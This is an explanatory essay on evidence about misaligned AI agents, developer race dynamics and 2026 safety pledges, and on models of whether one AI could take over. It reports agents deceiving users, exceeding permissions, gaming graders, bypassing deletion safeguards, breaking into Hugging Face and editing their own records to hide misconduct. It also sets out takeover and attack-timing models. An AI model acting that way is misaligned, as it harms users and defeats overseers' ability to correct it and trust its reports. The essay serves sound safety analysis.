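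METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, either to complete the task or to appear to have done so. METR was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It still concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made it robust against a serious attempt to shut it down.

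### Hostile aims or too much zeal

The same act of deception could come from a misaligned agent or from a neutral one that pursues its task too single-mindedly.

AISI itself concludes that the agents acted as they did to complete the task it had set them, which fits the neutral agent better. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the genie who grants a wish too literally. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* claims more generally that all current AI systems are engines that pursue the goals people give them. On this view, they lack good steering.

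What agents write while working offers some evidence that their misbehavior comes from misunderstanding rather than a secret plan. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses cases in which AIs exploit flaws in how people score their work. It cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of such episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. An agent with a secret plan would have less reason to explain itself openly. But the paper also describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, which is harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

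Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that training AIs to complete tasks gives them goals at several levels. An AI may "want" to finish its present task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. An AI with a lasting drive to gain abilities would count as misaligned. In the essay's main example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. This doesn't establish such a drive, because the agents may have broken in only to succeed at that test.

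Writers also use the same words for very different behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Its examples include coding agents that, while trying to achieve an objective, got around a safeguard against deleting files and so destroyed important ones. This is dangerous, but very different from planning to take power.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that agents on very difficult tasks often cheat without telling the user, even when the user would obviously want to know. The post calls current systems misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't. A reply to the post objects that current AIs do not strategically subvert their training or oversight, and generally admit mistakes when asked directly. *Alignment will happen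 by default* goes further, arguing that AIs are "really nice and somewhat naive".

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Redwood post mainly assesses what AIs do, while its critics put more weight on what the AIs are ultimately trying to achieve. An agent could cheat constantly and still have no aim that outlasts the task. By the definitions used here, that agent would be neutral, but too unreliable to trust with anything important.

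Better evidence would come from testing whether misconduct continues when it no longer helps with the task, and whether copies of a model working on unrelated tasks pursue a common goal. METR has asked for independent investigations into the motives behind serious incidents. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, researchers would need to run the models themselves and search the models' training data for similar behaviour. They could also retrain a model without part of that data and see whether the misconduct disappears.

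### Systematic and random error

Some harmful behaviour may serve no consistent aim at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by giving models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.12, incoherence is 75%. A better model might have less of both, with bias² of 0.01 and variance of 0.06, but its incoherence would be 86%.

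The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

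In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers expect failures by advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

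If they are right, copies of one model would fail together less often. Suppose a million copies each have an independent 1% chance of a harmful error. About 10,000 will fail, and the others may be able to outvote or correct them. If the error instead comes from a systematic flaw that the model has a 1% chance of having, there is a 1% chance that all the copies fail and a 99% chance that none do. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

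In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the paper switches between the two. RobertM also argues that the results, whatever they had been, would not justify conclusions about future alignment. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the basic finding but argues that the measure combines at least three types of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

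The experiments also leave out the most worrying cases. Most of the tasks had a known correct answer, and the researchers believe the training objectives suited those tasks. They expect bias to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing, and such mistakes are one likely cause of cheating. A model with a hidden long-term goal could also answer science questions honestly without adding to the measured bias.

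AISI's more recent results show both patterns. Whether Mythos 5 misbehaved varied a good deal from run to run, and it took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs. In its worst run, though, it pursued one objective through a long series of deceptive steps, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

### What passing a test can establish

A good test result is evidence of alignment only if misaligned AIs are less likely than aligned ones to achieve it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being aligned, and aligned models pass a test 95% of the time while misaligned ones pass 10% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is aligned to about 51%. If misaligned models also pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

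They might do so on purpose. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a very capable AI called Alex that understands its own training and the people who run it. While people remain in control, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing safe, whatever its other aims are. More tests of the same kind would then only give it more practice at appearing safe. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that their actions affected the real world, or how far they believed the test was fictional. That uncertainty makes good behaviour in a test as hard to interpret as bad behaviour.

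A test can miss rare misconduct even if the model isn't deceptive. The five models that showed no misconduct in AISI's evaluation had about nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaves in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving. With a million copies at work, even a much lower rate would produce many incidents.

Developers can use AIs to test other AIs, but shared errors weaken this check. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate the accuracy of less accurate models they graded, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong within a company's own family of models.

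Reading an agent's reasoning may reveal more than a test score does. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work for now. Monitoring could expose a plan to deceive, but finding no such plan would not prove that an agent is benevolent, because a neutral agent has no such plan either. To tell benevolent agents from neutral ones, testers would have to see what an AI does when people need protection from another AI and nobody has told it to help.

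## Competition and coordination among developers

Rivals affect how thoroughly a developer tests an AI before using it. A company that spends six months checking a model for hidden aims may lose its customers to a less careful competitor, or the competitor may build something so powerful that the company can no longer compete. Rivalry can therefore make misaligned agents more common even if every developer would prefer to build benevolent ones.

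### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly from 0 to µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels affect the outcome only through the competitive pressure they put on the winner.

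The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but can decide the race if they range from 0 to 1.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

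Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The calculation is simplest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth se to the team, because either AI would succeed with probability s and the team gains e if the successful AI is its own. The cost is that the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

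se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and µ and e are both 1. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The more capable team wins with a score of 0.3 to 0, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is c/(en − e + 1), or c/2 in this case. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and still wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

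If the teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's lead, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose. The weaker team could catch up by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's, and this is worthwhile unless the leader's safety level is Δ/e or less. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

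- **No capabilities known:** 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, and otherwise zero.
- **Own capability known:** 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).
- **All capabilities known:** 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to that expression.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
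|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Nobody knows what values of µ or e would describe real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk. It also doesn't include neutral agents or a mix of different kinds, because it assumes that a single AI determines the outcome.

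### Rivals, information and enmity

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own victory riskier. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

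This complicates the earlier calculation, in which ten independent developers had a 65% chance of producing at least one aligned system. That calculation assumed each developer had a 10% chance of success, however many there were. In the race with full enmity, µ at 1 and no team's capabilities known, each of n teams has a safety level of 1/n, which falls from 50% with two teams to 10% with ten. If every team finished its AI and the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would fall from 75% with two teams to 65% with ten, because the extra attempts don't make up for the lower care taken with each one.

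Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is never lower when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows where it stands can work out when cutting corners is to its advantage. Knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer or riskier than knowing only one's own, depending on the model's other parameters. In the table, publishing all capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, but raises it from 33% to 42% when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

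Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects. Merging also reduces the number of competitors. Secrecy about capabilities could undermine these efforts, since it makes trust harder to build.

### When regulation helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with many rounds, in which teams copy whatever strategy earns the most. A team can always follow safety precautions, always ignore them, or start out safe and then do whatever its rival did in the previous round. The simulation tracks the share of teams using each strategy, so its results resemble a mix of agents more than a single winner.

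In Han and colleagues' model of a development race, teams that ignore safety work v times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but with probability p they suffer a disaster that wipes out their winnings. In a short race, nearly all the payoff comes from the prize for finishing first. In one example, the prize is worth 100 per round when spread over the race, while the benefit from each round itself is 4.

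The table below shows the incentives when v is 1.5 and p is 0.6, ignoring the small benefits from each round. A safe team that shares the prize with another safe team gets a payoff of 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An unsafe team facing a safe rival takes the whole prize instead of half, and gets it 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only 40% of the time. On average, it therefore gets 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as much as it would by being safe. Each team does better by ignoring safety whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were safe than if neither were.

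Teams are collectively better off with safety when p is above 1 − 1/v, but they tend to adopt it on their own only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The 3 appears because an unsafe team wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5, while a safe team wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. When v is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

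In the model, regulation helps between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams take precautions without being required to. Below 0.33, compulsory precautions reduce welfare because the benefits of speed outweigh the added risk.

That last result depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the competing teams. With v at 1.5, recklessness yields higher welfare in the model even at a 30% chance of disaster, since a reckless team expects 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it would earn by being safe. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when the participants share the losses from a disaster. But if a catastrophe killed people outside the race, counting their losses would make regulation worthwhile at much lower probabilities of disaster.

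In a long race, the benefits from each round outweigh the distant prize. Safe teams do well if disasters are likely enough or if unsafe teams often get caught and lose that round's earnings. Copying a rival's last move also becomes more effective because teams have many rounds left to respond, but it makes little difference in a short race. In some long races, teams are more careful than is best for their average payoff, so Han and colleagues would encourage them to take more risks.

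Regulators may not know whether they face a race in which unsafe development harms the teams collectively or one in which speed is beneficial. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting teams choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely, then punishing only those that break it. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares this with punishing all unsafe behaviour. Both approaches reduce unsafe development in the first kind of race, but only punishing broken promises avoids slowing the second. This result holds only if broken promises are penalised, whether by peers or by an institution.

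### Incentives to be careful

In both models, safety is mainly a handicap in the race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that it can also be an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

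If careful work also attracts staff and customers, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would lose less ground by being safe. Suppose each point of safety sets a team back only 0.8 points in the race. With two teams, full enmity, µ at 1 and no known capabilities, the equilibrium safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the risk falls from 50% to 37.5%.

The main evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. He also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is not worthwhile if even the best practices are inadequate. Job candidates may also praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

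Customers want AI that works reliably, which gives developers a commercial reason to take some precautions. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, argues that teams need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. This argument applies best to faults that users notice, such as an assistant deleting their files. Customers have no way to identify and reject an assistant that works perfectly while hiding a long-term aim.

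Liability lowers a team's payoff from a disaster. If a team had to pay damages worth half as much as a success whenever its AI caused a disaster, the equilibrium safety level in the same two-team example would rise to about 0.83, with a 17% risk of disaster. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation, but thinks liability alone is not enough. Thezvi agrees with him on both points.

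Releasing a product also exposes it to users, journalists and outside researchers, who may find problems before the developer builds something more dangerous. This weakens the assumption that the first AI decides everything, and makes the race more like Han and colleagues' version, which has many rounds and a chance of getting caught. Scrutiny after release helps less if the developer has already used the model internally to help build its successor.

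The strength of these incentives depends on how much developers stand to gain by coming first. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first group to build superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming military and economic power. Someone who believes this will see customers and lawsuits as minor concerns. People who expect AI mainly to replace human labour, without letting anyone dominate the world, have more reason to protect a company's long-term reputation. Those who think nobody could control a superintelligence have little reason to want to build it first.

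### Pauses by single companies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the case in which all developers' capabilities are known and the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The pledge had bound only Anthropic, and dropping it gave rivals no new reason to be careful.

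In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several AI companies wrote in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. The letter is not binding, but it may have made later agreements easier, because companies are more likely to accept limits if they know their rivals see the same problem. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

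In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models while it improved their safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said this had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In both models, a company that pauses under these conditions risks letting its rivals catch up.

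Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of that lead.

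UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects continued during the pause and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and was reassigning more than 100 other employees. Moving staff may be a more lasting commitment than changing a date.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original schedule or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. But it accepts that the delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed it in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in those documents that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

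Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

None of these pauses binds a rival, but they could still persuade one to be more careful, either through the competition for staff and reputation that Amodei describes or by making restraint seem less of a disadvantage. However, if a pause uses up most of the leader's lead, the company in second place has a better chance of winning by taking less care.

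### Shared standards and proposed laws

A company could instead promise to slow down only if its rivals do. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge applied only if every rival also slowed down, and the blog predicted that one of them never would. Such a promise is easy to make, and it no longer binds the company if even one rival refuses.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development.

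OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. If the evaluators' findings reached other companies, each company would learn how careful the others were, which could solve part of the problem OpenAI described. According to thezvi, the companies have so far let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down. UA.News notes that Nvidia earns money from AI infrastructure and would receive fewer orders if companies trained fewer models. AI developers, by contrast, might gain financially from a joint slowdown, even without counting the lower risk. Each new generation of models costs much more than the last, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down would make it easier for investors to see how the developers could become profitable.

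On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, have an outsider assess them, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they are weak. In the race model's terms, the accord makes a company's safety level easier to check but doesn't set a minimum.

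After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Common minimum standards could affect how careful rivals are, especially if auditors reported violations to the other signatories. For now, a company that misses these deadlines breaks no law, though the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

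OpenAI proposed stricter common standards on 30 November. It wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and wants developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Its stated reason, quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, is that progress should continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

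OpenAI will also publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a rough indicator of their capability. Thresholds need a measure of this kind, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. But Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that publishing capabilities can make a hostile race more dangerous, because a company that sees how close its rivals are may feel pressure to neglect safety. If each company published its safeguards instead, it would avoid some of this risk and still reassure its rivals.

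Amodei's November proposals would bind all the leading US developers. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit AI's role in improving itself and the overall pace of progress at the frontier. Developers would be legally required to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a model, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026).

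A law of this kind is the clearest example from 2026 of a measure that could change a rival's safety level, because it would remove the advantage of skipping the wait. It would also avoid a legal problem with private agreements. UA.News reports that a joint slowdown by competitors might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful.

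David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Sacks's criticism would be stronger if the law covered small companies. Amodei wants it to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that line is. In the evolutionary models, the same rule can prevent a disaster in one kind of race and delay useful products in another, which is a different reason for caution.

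US law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each waiting period delayed US companies by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers never waited, two to six waiting periods would use up that lead. The actual delay would be shorter because other research could continue during the wait, and export controls might also slow Chinese developers.

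An agreement with China would reduce the problem, but the two governments have taken only smaller steps. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither step commits developers in either country to any level of safety. But regular contact could reduce hostility between the two countries, and a warning about an accident in one might lead developers in the other to fix the same fault.

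## One dominant AI or many

A race between developers can end with one AI in control of the world, or with several that cannot overrule one another. If one AI wins, its aims determine the outcome. It can protect people from every remaining misaligned AI if it is aligned, or shut down all the aligned ones, however many there are, if it is misaligned. If several AIs hold power, the outcome depends on each kind's share of that power and on which of them cooperate.

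### Bostrom's two outcomes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a **decisive strategic advantage** as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gains one depends largely on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible if takeoff lasts months or a few years.

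The advantage also depends on when progress speeds up. In a draft paper on this question, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example in which takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and it then reaches strong superintelligence in three months. When the leader gets there, its rival is six months into takeoff and still three months from the point where progress speeds up.

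An AI with this advantage might not use it. Bostrom points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not conquer the world. He expects an AI to hold back less, because it may care less about risk and wouldn't have to win over voters, generals and allies.

Bostrom also worries about a multipolar world at peace. If companies can copy an AI worker cheaply, they will make more copies until its wage barely covers the cost of running it. People who do the same work can't charge much more, and may not be able to live on that wage. He compares them to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own shares and land, which could make them very rich in a fast-growing economy. People without property would depend on charity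 or the state.

Competition could impoverish the AIs too. Software can be copied much faster than people can reproduce, so the number of digital minds could grow until each has only the resources it needs to keep running. In Bostrom's bleakest version, the economy is enormously productive but contains no conscious beings to enjoy it. These outcomes don't require misaligned agents, since neutral AIs that did their jobs would lower wages just as much.

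### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

How large does a lead have to be? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to answer this with a model of two power-seeking AIs, a leader and a follower. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the follower, while the follower prepares a defence. An attack always succeeds if the follower has no defence yet, and always fails if it has one. The model uses four lengths of time:

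- **Takeoff time (T)** runs from an AI's creation until it acts on its own and can start preparing an attack or a defence. This is narrower than the usual meaning of takeoff.
- **Lag time (L)** is how long after the leader the follower starts its takeoff.
- **Attack time (A)** is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- **Defence time (D)** is how long the follower needs to plan and complete its defence.

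If the leader starts its takeoff at time zero, it can attack at T + A. The follower starts at L, so it has a defence at L + T + D. One AI prevails if the attack comes first:

T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides, so it cancels:

A < L + D

Takeoff time does not affect the result because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs, so a takeoff of ten days or ten years delays the attack and the defence equally. But Bostrom's example shows that the model leaves out the effect of a capability gap, since it assumes a completed defence works however much more capable the attacker is. If a much stronger attacker could break through the defence, the speed and shape of the takeoff would matter, because they determine how far apart the two AIs' capabilities are when they fight.

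Nobody knows the values of A, L and D, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as uncertain. In one example, all three times are normally distributed. If the units are days, the attack time (A) has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, the lag (L) a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time (D) a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

One AI prevails if L + D − A is above zero. Its mean is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days. If the three times are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.36 days. Zero is therefore about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that one AI prevails is about 0.3%. If the mean lag is 25 days instead of 15, the mean rises to −2, zero is only 0.46 standard deviations above it, and the chance rises to about 32%.

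| Mean lag (days) | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

Ten more days of lag make a unipolar outcome about a hundred times as likely, so a small mistake about the lag could greatly change the forecast. Overconfidence about the lag could also distort it. If the mean stays at 15 days but the standard deviation is 10 instead of 3, the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 13% instead of 0.3%.

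People who can't estimate the lag, the attack time and the defence time may still be able to rank them. One AI always prevails if the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months but attacks and defences to take only days. This person might put a 92% probability on the rankings that guarantee a unipolar outcome. The total probability of a unipolar outcome is at least that high, because the lag and the defence time can together exceed the attack time even if neither does alone.

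The model can also include the extra time that alignment takes. If the follower is aligned and safety work makes its takeoff ten days longer than the leader's, T no longer cancels. The extra ten days have the same effect as ten more days of lag, and in the example they would raise the misaligned leader's chance of winning from 0.3% to 32%.

### Whether the leader would attack

The basic model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can. In a later version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let it compare the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. If it values victory at W, a failed attack at F and not attacking at N, and its chance of victory is p, it attacks when

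pW + (1 − p)F > N, or p > (N − F)/(W − F)

For example, if W is 100, N is 60 and F is 40, the leader attacks only if its chance of victory is above 33%. If failure brings heavy retaliation and F falls to 0, it needs a chance above 60%. If failing leaves the leader no worse off than not attacking, so that F equals N, any chance of victory is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to the leader than peace, because it removes a rival that might otherwise interfere or attack later. With W at 1,000 and the original values of N and F, a 2% chance of success would be enough to justify an attack. They therefore expect leaders to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This argument applies best to misaligned agents with vast ambitions. An AI with little to gain from power beyond a certain point would need much better odds, so they suggest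 building AIs with such limited goals. A neutral agent would have no reason of its own to attack, although its user might order it to.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. An AI that may be the follower is less likely to win and has more need to defend itself. A follower that attacks while the leader defends succeeds only when L + A is less than D, so the lag is now a disadvantage for the attacker.

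A unipolar outcome is less likely when there are more AIs, because the leader has to defeat all of them. If it has an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all four is 41%. It must also divide its resources among four attacks, which makes each one slower. However, if the same flaw makes every rival vulnerable, four rivals may be no harder to defeat than one.

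The model assumes that the AIs cannot avoid a fight by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a follower has little reason to make concessions if the leader can take them and attack anyway. If large gains from trade gave the leader a reason to keep its word, a multipolar outcome would be more likely.

### Offence and defence

The attack and defence times depend partly on the **offence-defence balance**, which is how much easier or harder it is to do harm than to prevent it with the same resources. If attack is easier, the follower probably needs longer to defend itself than the leader needs to attack, so the leader wins even with almost no lead.

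One argument against expecting a large change in the offense-defense balance is that rates of death in war show no clear long-run trend, despite great changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For instance, two countries that could easily destroy each other might stay at peace out of fear.

The balance can also change when both sides simply spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a search for software flaws in which attackers want to exploit the flaws and defenders want to fix them. The software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. (Here A and D are numbers of flaws, not lengths of time.) The defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to have this many that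 the defender hasn't found:

A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can exploit about nine, because the two sides mostly find different ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can exploit 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

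Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a front, and an attacker can concentrate its forces to break through them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front densely, further growth in both armies no longer helps the attacker.

Missile attacks on a ship may be an exception. If the ship fires one defensive missile at each incoming one, and each has an 80% chance of stopping its target, about two missiles get through in an attack of ten and about 20 in an attack of a hundred. The ship can't easily stop the rest by firing a wall of missiles, since they would get in one another's way. An AI that could protect its software completely might still be unable to protect the building that houses it.

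For software, much depends on whether defenders can find flaws faster than programmers create new ones. The simple model leaves out new flaws and assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which automated tools might make more likely. If rival AIs think alike, the follower may be better at guessing where the leader will attack.

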